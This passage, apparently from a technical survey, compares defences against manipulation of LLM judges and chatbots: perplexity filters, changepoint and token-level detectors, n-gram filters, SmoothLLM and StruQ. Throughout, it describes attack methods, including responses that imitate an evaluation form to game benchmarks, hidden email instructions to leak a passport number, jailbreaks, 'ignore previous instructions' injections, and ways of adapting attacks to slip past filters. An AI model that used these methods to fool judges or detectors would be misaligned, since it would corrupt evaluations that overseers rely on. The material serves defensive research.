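Some of these misses did little damage. Padding and popularity claims raised the judge's score by 0.02 and 0.03 points, less than the normal variation between runs. When Alazraki and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku as judges, padding, popularity claims and invented citations all lowered the score. The steered responses are the most serious miss in the table because they gained 0.64 points with the original judge and between 0.31 and 0.49 with the other three.

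Alazraki and colleagues also write that Zheng and colleagues found their own attack largely detectable by perplexity. But Zheng and colleagues reported that the plain structured response was largely undetectable this way.

### Text that people can spot and text that nobody spots

People flagged nearly every popularity claim, invented citation and "refined" answer, so these texts were easy to detect even though they passed the filter. But people flagged steered responses about as rarely as unaltered ones.

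Sixteen machine-learning experts each labelled 25 responses as attacked or not attacked. Their instructions described all six kinds of manipulation, including the exact format of the invented citations. The high detection rates therefore apply to readers who know what to look for. Someone without those instructions might well mistake an invented book for a real one.

The annotators also wrongly flagged more of the unaltered responses than the filter did, 12% compared with at most 5%. Adjusting the filter's threshold so that it also flagged 12% would have reduced its misses, but could hardly have closed the gap on popularity claims, since the annotators caught all of them and the filter caught 7%.

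People can easily spot a popularity claim because it has no place in an answer. But perplexity mainly measures how ordinary the English is, and a popularity claim is ordinary enough that a scoring model can predict the rest of the sentence fairly well after a few words.

People can also spot the structured response from the AlpacaEval test. It looks like an evaluation form instead of an answer, and it is identical across all 805 responses. It succeeded because no one has to read the responses on an automated benchmark.

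Steered responses are harder to detect. The experiment's 400 responses were split into seven groups of about 57, so the rates of 14% and 12% represent about eight and seven flagged responses. A sample of this size could hide a modest difference, but it rules out detection close to the near-perfect rate for popularity claims.

Alazraki and colleagues also checked whether the steered responses were actually better. Experts who did not know which responses were steered gave them an average of 6.24 out of 10, compared with 6.22 for the unaltered ones. On mathematics and reasoning questions, averaged over three models, 44.2% of the steered answers were correct, compared with 45.9% of the unaltered ones. Yet the judge's average score for Command R7B's mathematics answers rose from 3.43 to 6.51 with steering. The steered answers usually set out their reasoning in separate paragraphs with headings.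 The researchers suggest that this layout alone may explain the higher scores.

If so, a steered response is an ordinary answer in a format that the judge overrates. A developer could train a chatbot to use the same format because users like it, and its text might be identical. Only the reason for the format would differ, and no detector can infer that from the text. Any rule that rejected the steered responses would therefore also reject the chatbot's similar ones.

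Padded answers fall between these two cases. People flagged about half of them, probably because honest chatbots are often long-winded too.

### Hidden instructions, role-play and sales talk

The same pattern appears outside benchmarks. In the Gemini tests described earlier, an email contained hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Shi and colleagues tested the perplexity filter on readable and unreadable versions of the attack, and the filter worked well on the unreadable ones.

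| Model under attack | Unreadable attacks caught | Ordinary emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with attacks developed on Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.56% |

Gemma 2 is a smaller, openly released Google model. These rates may be based on a small number of attacks, since Shi and colleagues give the second more exactly as 68.75%, which is 11 out of 16.

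At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter caught none of the readable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were of two kinds. Without a defence, the most successful readable attacks of the two kinds worked 98.2% and 87.8% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the most successful unreadable attack. An attacker blocked by the filter could therefore have switched to readable instructions and succeeded nearly as often.

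When Shi and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro itself whether the material contained hidden instructions, it recognised at least 98.7% of each kind of attack and wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary emails. The detection rate is probably optimistic because none of the attacks had been adapted to this defence. Still, the result shows that the readable emails contained evidence of manipulation that perplexity missed.

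The most one-sided result for jailbreaks comes from *Breaking the Assumptions*, in which a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records, although 346 were successful attacks. The prompts came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and used devices such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The detector used 10-token windows, so dilution in a long prompt is unlikely to explain the result.

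The 3,000 records are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The study used 100 prompts, six chatbots and five thresholds, and counted every combination as a record. If a single reference model scored the prompts, each prompt had the same perplexity for all six chatbots, and any prompt below the lowest threshold was also below the other four. The result then amounts to 100 prompts that all stayed below the lowest threshold. If these were a random sample of such prompts, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 3%.

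The successful attacks were also concentrated in a few models. By the paper's percentages, 260 of the 346 were against Granite 4.1, an IBM model, and none were against OLMo 3.1 or Qwen 3.6, which refused all the prompts without help from the filter. The number of successes therefore depends mainly on which chatbots the researchers chose, so only the lack of detections is evidence about the filter.

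*Breaking the Assumptions* concludes that no threshold could catch these prompts without rejecting most ordinary ones, but the study did not test the detector on ordinary prompts, so it has no false-positive rate to support the claim. The claim may still be true, since Alon and Kamfonas had already found that human-written jailbreaks and ordinary prompts had similar perplexities.

Tests on product listings provide that missing comparison. Yu and colleagues, whose work on optimised strings was discussed earlier, mainly studied listings with added sales arguments in fluent English. Some were step-by-step arguments for buying the product, and others were invented customer reviews that criticised named competitors. The model that ranked the products and web pages in the test placed the promoted item in the top three 57% of the time with these additions, compared with 17% without them.

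Yu and colleagues set the windowed filter's threshold to flag 1% of honest texts, and the filter flagged 1.3% in the test. It caught 2.8% of the step-by-step arguments and 5.4% of the invented reviews.

Even this small advantage over the false-positive rate may come entirely from the length of the manipulated texts, not from their sales arguments. Their median length was 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for the honest texts. Although the filter read only the first 1,024 tokens, a typical manipulated text still had about three times as many windows. If every window is equally likely to cause a false alarm, a rate of 1.3% for the shorter texts becomes about 4% for texts with three times as many windows. The two detection rates lie on either side of that figure.

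A character limit did far better than perplexity on these texts. It caught 87% of the arguments and 80% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.1% of honest texts. Sellers could avoid the limit by writing less, but the shortened versions reached the top three less than half as often as the full ones.

### Ordinary text that is hard to predict

A filter can also fail because the ordinary text around a manipulation is hard to predict. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in a small test in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They attacked Qwen2.5 models trained to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, by adding a string to the end of each text. They generated the string with a method designed to keep its perplexity low.

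The attack raised the highest perplexity of any 10-token window in only 2 of 21 texts. The average perplexity over all windows rose in 9 texts and fell in 12, so the added string made the text look more natural more often than not.

Before the attack, the texts' highest windowed perplexities already ranged from 300,000 to 2.7 million, while Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 20,000. Even a string that is very hard to predict might not stand out in such texts.

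However, the published values suggest a weakness in the test. In 13 of the 21 cases, the highest value before the attack was the same, about 1.25 million. These texts may have shared a passage that set the maximum each time, such as the wording that introduces the classification task. A filter that skipped this passage might have found more of the strings. The 21 cases also probably came from only about a dozen original texts, since the averages before the attack take only 12 different values.

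Howe and colleagues conclude that perplexity filtering could be useful alongside other defences but is not practical on its own, because perplexity varied so much between texts that any threshold would produce many false positives or many misses. Their test is too small to show how many of either to expect, but the conclusion agrees with the larger studies.

In some collections, manipulated text is more predictable than genuine text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) examined passages planted in collections of documents that a model searches before answering questions. In a financial collection, the manipulated passages had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the genuine ones. When one passage of each kind was picked at random, the manipulated one was more predictable about four times out of five. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text would reject genuine passages first.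 Rejecting low-perplexity passages instead would not solve the problem, because it would penalise the most clearly written genuine passages.

Filters for training data are similarly insensitive to poisoned text, which is planted to change the behaviour of models trained on it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a test of a perplexity filter on reviews poisoned with a rare trigger word. The filter's removal rate was only 3.4 percentage points higher for poisoned reviews than for clean ones, even though rare words are hard to predict and should make such reviews relatively easy to catch.

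### What the filter was built to do

Defenders of the filter can reply that it does what it was built to do. Shi and colleagues expected it to work only on attacks that people cannot read, and the results matched. *Breaking the Assumptions* interprets its own result the same way.

This is a convincing defence of the design, because finding gibberish is a different task from finding readable text that misleads a model. In the same experiment and with the same threshold, the filter caught 96% of the odd phrases but missed 93% of the popularity claims.

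The reply does not justify using the filter for the second job, though researchers often use it that way. Alazraki and colleagues call perplexity analysis the established way to detect attacks on model outputs, and Li and colleagues included it in their comparison of defences for judges. A paper may then present a low detection rate as evidence that an attack is hard to notice. That evidence can be weak. The popularity claims passed the filter 93% of the time, but the annotators noticed every one. The human results provide much more of the evidence that steered responses are hard to detect.

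The filter is also more useful when attackers need unreadable text. They did not need it against Gemini 1.5 Pro, but they did against the four openly available judges in the AlpacaEval experiments, so a filter that caught only the optimised prefixes could have prevented nearly all of the wins there.

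## Detectors that read the same token probabilities differently

The windowed filter scores a text by the perplexity of its least predictable window. It could miss texts because the token probabilities don't distinguish them from normal text, or because it uses too little of the information in those probabilities. Several groups have built detectors that use the same probabilities in a different calculation. Their papers do not test the structured response that Zheng and colleagues wrote, so we can only infer whether these detectors would catch it.

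### Adding up small rises in entropy

CPD Online, the detector that Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared with the windowed filter, measures entropy instead of surprisal. Entropy is the average surprisal that a model expects just before the next token appears:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to three tokens and zero to the rest, the entropy is 1.04 nats, whichever token follows. An absurd word after "The capital of France is" therefore has high surprisal at a point of low entropy. The word affects entropy only at later positions, if it makes the rest of the text harder to predict.

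CPD stands for changepoint detection, the search for the moment when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. The detector assumes that an attacker has added an optimised string to the end of a user's message, and it looks for a lasting rise in entropy:

1. It computes the entropy at every token of the system prompt. The median of these values is the baseline. Their typical distance from the median, multiplied by 1.4826, is the scale.
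2. For each token of the user's message, it subtracts the baseline from the entropy and divides by the scale. The result, Z, is positive when the model is less certain than usual.
3. It adds up the Z values with a one-sided CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method that E. S. Page published in 1954.
4. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

The sum after token t is

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

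It starts at zero and can't go negative, so a long predictable passage can't offset a later rise. The constant k makes the detector ignore small rises, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues set k to zero in their main tests. In the invented example below, the baseline is 3 nats, the scale is 1 nat and the threshold is 4.

| Token | Entropy (nats) | Z | Sum W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
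| 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The third token has the highest entropy, but the fourth brings the sum back to zero. The next four tokens each raise the sum by a smaller amount, triggering the alarm at token 8. The detector places the start of the attack at token 5, the first token after the sum was last at zero.

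The test used the 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 perplexity-matched ordinary prompts mentioned earlier. The attacks came from five search methods. Half of the ordinary prompts came from a multilingual question collection and half from an instruction collection. The researchers chose each detector's threshold on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a detector scores a random attack prompt higher than a random ordinary one.

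| Model | F1, best windowed filter | F1, CPD Online | Ranking score, windowed | Ranking score, CPD Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

These gains are moderate, since a detector that flags everything would get an F1 score of 0.67. CPD Online was clearly better at finding the string. Of the prompts it flagged with LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% were attacks in which the alarm came only inside the string, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. The other 20.4% of the prompts CPD Online flagged were ordinary ones.

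The improvement comes from summing the values, and entropy contributes nothing to it. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues summed surprisal the same way with LLaMA-2-7B, the F1 score rose from 0.82 to 0.87. With only the highest value in each prompt, surprisal scored 0.73 and entropy 0.70. The researchers kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

The advantage also disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers set the threshold with one of the search methods left out, then tested on that method alone. Across three versions of this test, CPD Online averaged F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.49, and the windowed filter 0.47 to 0.51. The comparison slightly favours the windowed filter, because the researchers picked its best window length after seeing the results. Both scores are low partly because each test contained far fewer attacks than ordinary prompts.

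False positives are a larger obstacle to using CPD Online alone. On a separate set of prompts, at the threshold with the best F1 score, it caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of ordinary prompts. A windowed filter caught 82% and flagged 37%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore suggest using CPD Online to decide which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier. In a simulated stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard, a classifier from Meta, and lowered the share of attacks caught from 85% to 82%. The ordinary prompts in that stream had about three times the perplexity of the attacks, which puts a perplexity filter at a greater disadvantage than CPD Online.

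CPD Online would probably let the structured response through. Entropy is very low in the row of closing braces, so the sum stays at zero there, and the imitation form would have to raise the sum to the threshold. Alshaalan and Rodrigues show an example threshold of 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B, which a 100-token form would reach if its Z values averaged 0.44. This is possible because the headings and field names are new to the model. But a 400-token honest answer would reach the same threshold with an average of only 0.11, so a benchmark would need a higher threshold. The structured response is short, so the sum has little room to build up, and the repeated layout would also pull it back down.

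A CUSUM of decreases in entropy might do better. If each brace had a Z value of −1.5, a row of 30 would bring the sum to 45. Legitimate divider lines and repetitive code would also raise it.

*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, by Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, describes SENTRY, a detector that measures the entropy of the model's output instead of its input and gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning. SENTRY is unlikely to help with AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge's output is a single label. The entropy of that label measures the judge's confidence, which can be just as high when an attack caused the win as when the win was deserved.

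### Labelling each token

*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that labels every token as normal or adversarial by comparing two explanations of it. Under the first, the token is normal and comes from a language model, so its penalty is its surprisal. Under the second, the token is adversarial and is drawn uniformly at random from the printable tokens, so its penalty is the logarithm of the number of printable tokens.

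Ordinary text also contains rare words, so judging each token alone would produce many errors. Hu and colleagues add a penalty for every change of label between neighbouring tokens, an idea they take from a statistical method called the fused lasso. The detector picks the labels with the lowest total cost:

Σ [(1 − cᵢ) · sᵢ + cᵢ · (a + μ)] + λ · Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ|

Here cᵢ is 0 for a normal token and 1 for an adversarial one, sᵢ is the token's surprisal, and a is the penalty for a random token. The constant μ makes the adversarial label more or less likely overall, and λ is the penalty for each change of label. By default, μ is −1 and λ is 20.

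If there are 50,000 printable tokens, a is 10.8 nats, so the adversarial label adds 9.8 nats per token to the total that the detector minimizes. If ten consecutive tokens have a surprisal of 13 nats each, labelling them adversarial lowers the total by 32 nats. At the end of a prompt, this requires one change of label, which adds 20 nats, so the detector marks the string. In the middle of a text, the two changes required add 40 nats, and the detector leaves the string unmarked. Labelling a single rare word at 16 nats adversarial would save only 6.2 nats before the label changes are counted, so it also stays normal.

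The detector finds the labels that minimise its objective in time proportional to the length of the text. At each token, the algorithm keeps only the best labelling so far that ends in "normal" and the best that ends in "adversarial". At the last token, it picks the better of the two and traces its labels back to the start. The detector ignores the first token's surprisal, which is high merely because nothing precedes it.

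A second version turns the same penalties into probabilities. It treats the labels as a chain in which each depends directly on its neighbours, and it makes a labelling less probable the higher its penalty. Summing over all possible labellings gives the probability that each token is adversarial and the probability that the text contains no adversarial tokens. For one harmful request, the probability of no adversarial tokens was 0.99997, and adding an optimised string lowered it to about 10⁻²⁷.

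Hu and colleagues tested both versions on 107 requests containing adversarial strings generated by GCG and on requests without them. Both versions classified every prompt correctly with each of eight scoring models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. With the smallest GPT-2 and default settings, the first version found 98% of the string tokens, and about 89% of the tokens it marked were part of a string.

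The perfect scores show little about false positives because the ordinary texts were short requests in plain English, without the code, tables or foreign languages that cause trouble for perplexity filters. GCG strings are also the easiest kind to detect. Hu and colleagues state that their method assumes attacks have high perplexity and occur in unbroken sequences, and that it may need revision if attackers change their methods.

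The structured response does not fit the first assumption. With the default settings, the detector would flag ten consecutive tokens in the middle of the text only if their average surprisal exceeded 13.8 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a million per token. Headings and field names are much more predictable than that. Even the gibberish in the earlier window example, at 9 nats per token, would count as normal. The detector would almost certainly pass the structured response, though this too is untested.

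The method could work better if its second explanation were a language model that has just processed the judge's evaluation form, instead of a random draw. Suppose the form's wording has an average loss of 4 nats per token under GPT-2 and 0.5 under the second model. With μ at zero, assigning a copied passage of 12 tokens to the second model would reduce its loss by 42 nats, enough to outweigh the penalty for two changes of label. The detector would then search for text that resembles the form. An attacker who knew this could reword the imitation, though that might weaken its effect on the judge.

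### Counting pairs of words

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the neural scoring model with a table of counts. The table records how often one token follows another in about a trillion tokens of books, web pages, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. A token's probability is the number of times it followed the previous token, divided by the number of times the previous token occurred. The researchers add one to every count so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero.

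Such a model needs no graphics processor, because scoring a text only requires looking up its pairs. Anyone can also see which pairs raised the perplexity and what kind of text they usually come from. Longer sequences separated attacks from ordinary text less well, since most of them never occur in the data, even in a collection this large.

The filter scores windows of eight tokens, each containing seven pairs of adjacent tokens. Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold at a perplexity of 38,276, which 99.9% of windows from real text stay below. At that threshold, the filter also passed 99.9% of the prompts in a separate collection of instructions. The threshold corresponds to an average of 10.6 nats per pair, or 74 nats per window. A pair with a probability of one in a million would contribute only 13.8 nats, so the other six would still have to average 10 to reach the threshold. The filter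 therefore flags a window only when nearly every pair in it is rare.

This stopped almost all the strings from GCG and from PRS, an attack that changes tokens at random and keeps the changes that help. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the filter. For PRS, they accepted a change only if the new string passed, and drew replacements from the 100,000 most common pairs. Across ten chatbots, PRS succeeded on an average of 89% of harmful requests without the filter, and the adapted version succeeded on 82% with it. The filter reduced success more on Llama-2-7B, from 82% to 63%. A threshold that passed only 95% of real text kept success on that model to about 25% on a smaller set of requests, but rejecting one window of real text in twenty would be impractical for most services.

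The filter's rejection rate also varies widely by language. When the researchers translated 300 harmful requests, it rejected 68.7% of those in Finnish, 29% of those in German, 0.3% of the English originals, and none in Chinese or Korean. They attribute much of this difference to grammar, because languages with many word endings produce more rare combinations.

Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to filters that use Llama-2-7B's own perplexity, like those tested in 2023. The adapted PRS got past such filters, as Jain and colleagues had warned better search methods might.

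| Filter on Llama-2-7B | Attacks that succeeded | Median computation per attack (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Word-pair counts | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| The model's own perplexity, windowed | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The strings that passed the windowed filter also passed one that scored the whole prompt. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that a model's own perplexity gives a false sense of robustness. An attack on a filter that uses it takes about 4.5 times as much computation as an attack on the word-pair filter, because the attacker has to run the language model on every candidate, but it is no less likely to succeed. An evaluator with limited compute could mistake this extra computation for real protection. The comparison covers only 50 requests and one chatbot, so the equal success rates are approximate.

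Word-pair counts have one advantage on structured responses. A model that looks back only one token gives a field name the same probability every time, so repeated layout would no longer hide the unpredictable tokens around it.

This would probably not be enough to catch the form. The form is unlikely to contain seven rare pairs in a row, because its instructions are plain English and the counts include a large collection of code, in which closing braces, quotation marks and colons often follow one another. Boreiko and colleagues' adapted strings were much stranger and still passed. A far lower threshold might catch the form, but names, foreign words and unusual code also consist of rare pairs.

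### Lower limits and differences between windows

Flagging text that is too predictable is the most direct answer to a row of closing braces. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tried such a rule on texts written to manipulate judge models. Their filter uses GPT-2 and flags a text in any of these cases:

- Its perplexity is below 5.
- Its perplexity is above 100.
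- The perplexities of its 50-token windows have a standard deviation above 20.
- The highest window perplexity is more than five times the lowest.

The study tested four attacks on five judges, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The simplest told the judge directly to give a high score. Another put a list of long, rare words before the command. A third disguised the command as an official notice. The fourth used automated search to combine and improve such texts, and also favoured candidates that looked hard to detect.

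| Attack | Flagged by the perplexity rules |
|---|---|
| Direct command | 54.7% |
| Rare words, then a command | 61.8% |
| Disguised command | 47.3% |
| Automated search | 41.6% |

These rates look much better than those for readable manipulation in other studies, where perplexity filters often caught less than a tenth of it. For three of the four attacks, the perplexity rules also caught more than Maloyan and Namiot's other two filters, one based on suspicious phrases and the other on a trained classifier.

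However, Maloyan and Namiot do not report how many ordinary texts the rules flagged, and that number could be high. If ten tokens of the direct command, at 4 nats each, fall in a 50-token window whose other tokens average 3 nats, the window's perplexity rises only from 20 to about 25. Such a small change would rarely push a text over any of the four limits. The ordinary writing around the command was probably enough to get many of these texts flagged.

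The limits are strict. A fivefold difference in perplexity between two windows is a difference of only 1.6 nats in average surprisal, so an honest answer with a paragraph at 3 nats per token and a repetitive table at 1.2 would exceed the limit. The lower limit of 5 is also close to the normal range for chatbot responses, which a benchmark needs to let through. In experiments by Holtzman and colleagues, text from top-k sampling had an average perplexity of 6.88.

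Still, these rules have a better chance of catching the structured response than any other detector in this section, because they react to predictable text as well as unpredictable text. Suppose 40 of the 50 tokens in one window are braces at 0.1 nats each and the other ten are at 4 nats each, which gives the window a perplexity of about 2.4. If a later window of the form has a perplexity of 25, the ratio is about 10, and the filter flags the text. With only 30 braces in the first window, its perplexity would be 5.3, and the ratio would fall just below the limit. GPT-2's tokenizer can also merge several braces into one token, which would shorten the row of braces, and an attacker could break up the row.

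The lower limit has not become standard, even in the same line of work. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) sets out a layered defence whose first check rejects a request only if its perplexity is above a threshold.

Scoring the structured response and the reference responses with GPT-2 would show which of the four limits the structured response breaks, and how many honest answers break the same ones.

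## What other detectors would need to achieve

A defence that replaces the perplexity filter on an automated benchmark would have to do six things:

1. Check that each response addresses its instruction.
2. Recognise text that poses as part of the judge's form or gives the judge commands.
3. Notice when one submission gives the same output to every instruction.
4. Spare ordinary code and tables.
5. Leave the scores of honest models unchanged.
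6. Keep working when the adversary knows how it works.

Studies of judge defences usually cover only one or two of these points, and the literature is scattered. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works and kept 45, which came from several research communities.

### Relevance and repetition

Zheng and colleagues did not test whether a relevance check would catch the structured response, but one could work as follows. For each of the 805 responses, a language model is given the response and ten instructions, including the real one, and picks the instruction that the response answers. If every response is the same fixed text, the model can only guess, so it should be right about 80 times. If a third of an honest chatbot's responses were refusals or too general to match, and the model guessed on those and matched all the others, it would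 be right about 560 times. The check would not penalise individual refusals, because it assesses the entry as a whole.

An attacker could pass a relevance check by answering the question first. Zheng and colleagues also appended their cheating text to real answers from GPT-3.5. With openly released models as judges, the combination reached win rates above 90% after optimisation. To catch this, a relevance check would have to examine each passage separately.

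Irrelevant passages can influence a judge even when they contain no commands. In a single example, Li and colleagues added repetitive, off-topic text to a flawed response and sent it to PAI-Judge, a commercial judge from Alibaba Cloud. The flawed part stayed the same, but the overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 as the added text grew longer.

Detecting a null model by its repetition is even easier. A program can compare the 805 outputs and report exact duplicates, which an honest chatbot would rarely produce apart from standard refusals. Adding a random number to each copy would defeat an exact comparison, so the program should look for long passages that many responses share. Honest chatbots reuse stock phrases, but rarely passages of a hundred tokens. This check would also catch a fixed cheating text appended to real answers.

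The attacker would next have a language model reword the cheating text for every response. How much of the text's effect would survive the rewording is unknown. The repetition check also needs many outputs from the same source, so it suits a leaderboard but doesn't help a judge that receives one response from an unknown user.

### Reminders and secret forms

The simplest defence against a response that imitates the evaluation form is to tell the judge which instructions to follow. Zheng and colleagues tried this with Self-Reminder, a technique that adds a safety message to a model's instructions. They told the judge to prioritise the first instruction, both in its standing instructions and in the evaluation form. The structured response's length-controlled win rate fell from 76.8% to 62.5%, and its discrete win rate from 64.2% to 42.6%. A text that answers nothing still won about 343 of 805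 comparisons. The reminder relies on the judge to distinguish the real form from the imitation, which the judge had already failed to do.

A benchmark could also keep its real form secret and publish only paraphrases. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite AlpacaEval's form in four ways. They optimised a prefix using only the rewritten forms, then tested it on the real one, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge. Its length-controlled win rate was 92.1%, compared with 95.4% for a prefix optimised on the real form.

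Secrecy therefore did little to stop the optimised prefix, which accounts for nearly all the success with this judge. The test does not show whether a hand-written imitation would still fool GPT-4 if its author had never seen the real form.

Results from the weaker versions of the structured response suggest that copied wording affects GPT-4's judgments. The intermediate version leaves out the imitation heading for the instruction, and its length-controlled win rate was 38.8%. The simplest version also leaves out the heading and sentence that introduce the models' outputs, and it reached only 16.9%. A benchmark's operators could search responses for long passages copied from its form. Attackers would then have to use one of the weaker versions or find a paraphrase that works as well as the original.

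### Separating instructions from data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the underlying problem to an old weakness of the telephone network. Payphones signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2,600 Hz tone over the voice line, so people could make free calls by playing the tone into the handset. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. A judge that receives its instructions and the responses as one block of text has the same weakness.

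StruQ separates the two in three steps:

1. The developer supplies the trusted instruction and the untrusted data separately.
2. A program joins them using reserved tokens as separators. It first deletes any copies of these separators from the data, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one copy can join the halves of another.
3. A language model trained on this format follows only the instruction that comes before the data.

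The training examples teach the model to ignore instructions in the data. About half are ordinary, and in the rest Chen and colleagues added a second instruction to the data, sometimes after a fake response that made the original task look finished. The correct output always answers only the original instruction.

The StruQ paper tested its defense on two small open models by hiding in the data a command to print a particular word. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

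| Attack | Llama-7B, no defence | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, no defence | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore previous instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake response and new instruction, exact separators | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| The same with slightly altered separators (best variant) | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Text written by an attacking language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
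| String optimised with GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The attacks with a fake response most resemble the structured response, since they also imitate the surrounding format and then start a new task. StruQ stopped nearly all of them but did much worse against optimised strings, most of which a perplexity filter would catch. The two defences might therefore work well together, although an attacker can also optimise a string to pass the filter.

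Attacks written by another language model sometimes succeeded by making the command look like part of the task. In one case, the real instruction was to navigate to Hollywood, and the attack's command was to print the word as a signal that the model had arrived.

StruQ had little effect on ordinary answers. On the original version of AlpacaEval, the Llama model's win rate changed from 67.2% to 67.6% and the Mistral model's from 80.0% to 78.7%, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

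StruQ separates an instruction from a single block of data, but a pairwise judge receives two responses written by different parties. If both went into the same block, one response could still include a fake ending followed by an empty text presented as the other response. The format would need reserved separators around each response, and the judge would need training examples in which one response contains a fake version of the other.

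Most benchmark developers can't retrain their judge because they pay a company such as OpenAI for access to it. They depend on the company to build in the separation. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI did this for GPT-4o mini with a related method, the instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by the authority of their source.

### Random changes to the text

SmoothLLM makes random changes to a text, on the theory that an attack depends on exact wording more than ordinary text does. Zheng and colleagues tested three versions on the structured response. One inserts characters, one swaps characters for random ones, and one overwrites an unbroken block of characters, called a patch.

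| Defence | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Insert, 20% of characters | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Swap, 20% of characters | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Patch, 20% of characters | 28.9% | 16.8% |

The first two work because they scatter changes across the whole text. If every character has a 20% chance of changing, a 16-character field name such as "model_identifier" survives intact only about 3% of the time, so the imitation usually no longer matches the form it copies. A patch is less destructive because it leaves the other 80% of the text untouched, and it may fall on the row of closing braces.

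But the judge also penalized honest responses for altered characters. When Zheng and colleagues altered only 1.25% of the characters in ordinary GPT-4o responses, or roughly one typing error every 14 words, the model's win rate fell to nearly zero. At this rate, the field name would remain intact 82% of the time, so enough changes to ruin the scores of honest responses would still leave much of the imitation in place.

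If the judge compared altered responses with an unaltered reference, that may explain part of the loss. Altering both by the same amount would be fairer, but the judge would then be comparing two damaged texts. Its verdicts on code would be especially doubtful, since one wrong character can stop a program from running.

### Eight defences compared

In the translation test described earlier, Li and colleagues compared the two perplexity filters with a language model asked to spot attacks and with five ways of changing the judge's input. One of these was an adaptation of StruQ that kept the separators and the filtering but did not retrain the judge.

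| Defence | How it works | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Rejects unpredictable text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | Rejects text with an unpredictable stretch | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| LLM-based detector | Asks a language model to identify attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenization | Splits words into unusual tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
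| Delimiters | Marks where the response begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Sandwich prompt | Repeats the judge's task after the response | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning | Tells the judge to expect manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Adapted StruQ | Uses separators without retraining | 59.8% | 84.1% |

For the three detectors, the last column shows the share of ordinary inputs they accepted. For the other defences, it shows how closely the judge's scores for unmanipulated responses matched its usual ones.

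Delimiters, repetition of the task and warnings hardly interfered with honest responses, but they did not stop the attacks either. The published reductions imply that about 59.7% of attacks succeeded with no defence, slightly fewer than with any of these three. The adapted StruQ lowered the success rate by 6.5 points from its own, higher baseline. The original lowered it far more against hand-written attacks, which suggests that most of StruQ's protection comes from training, although the models and attacks also differed.

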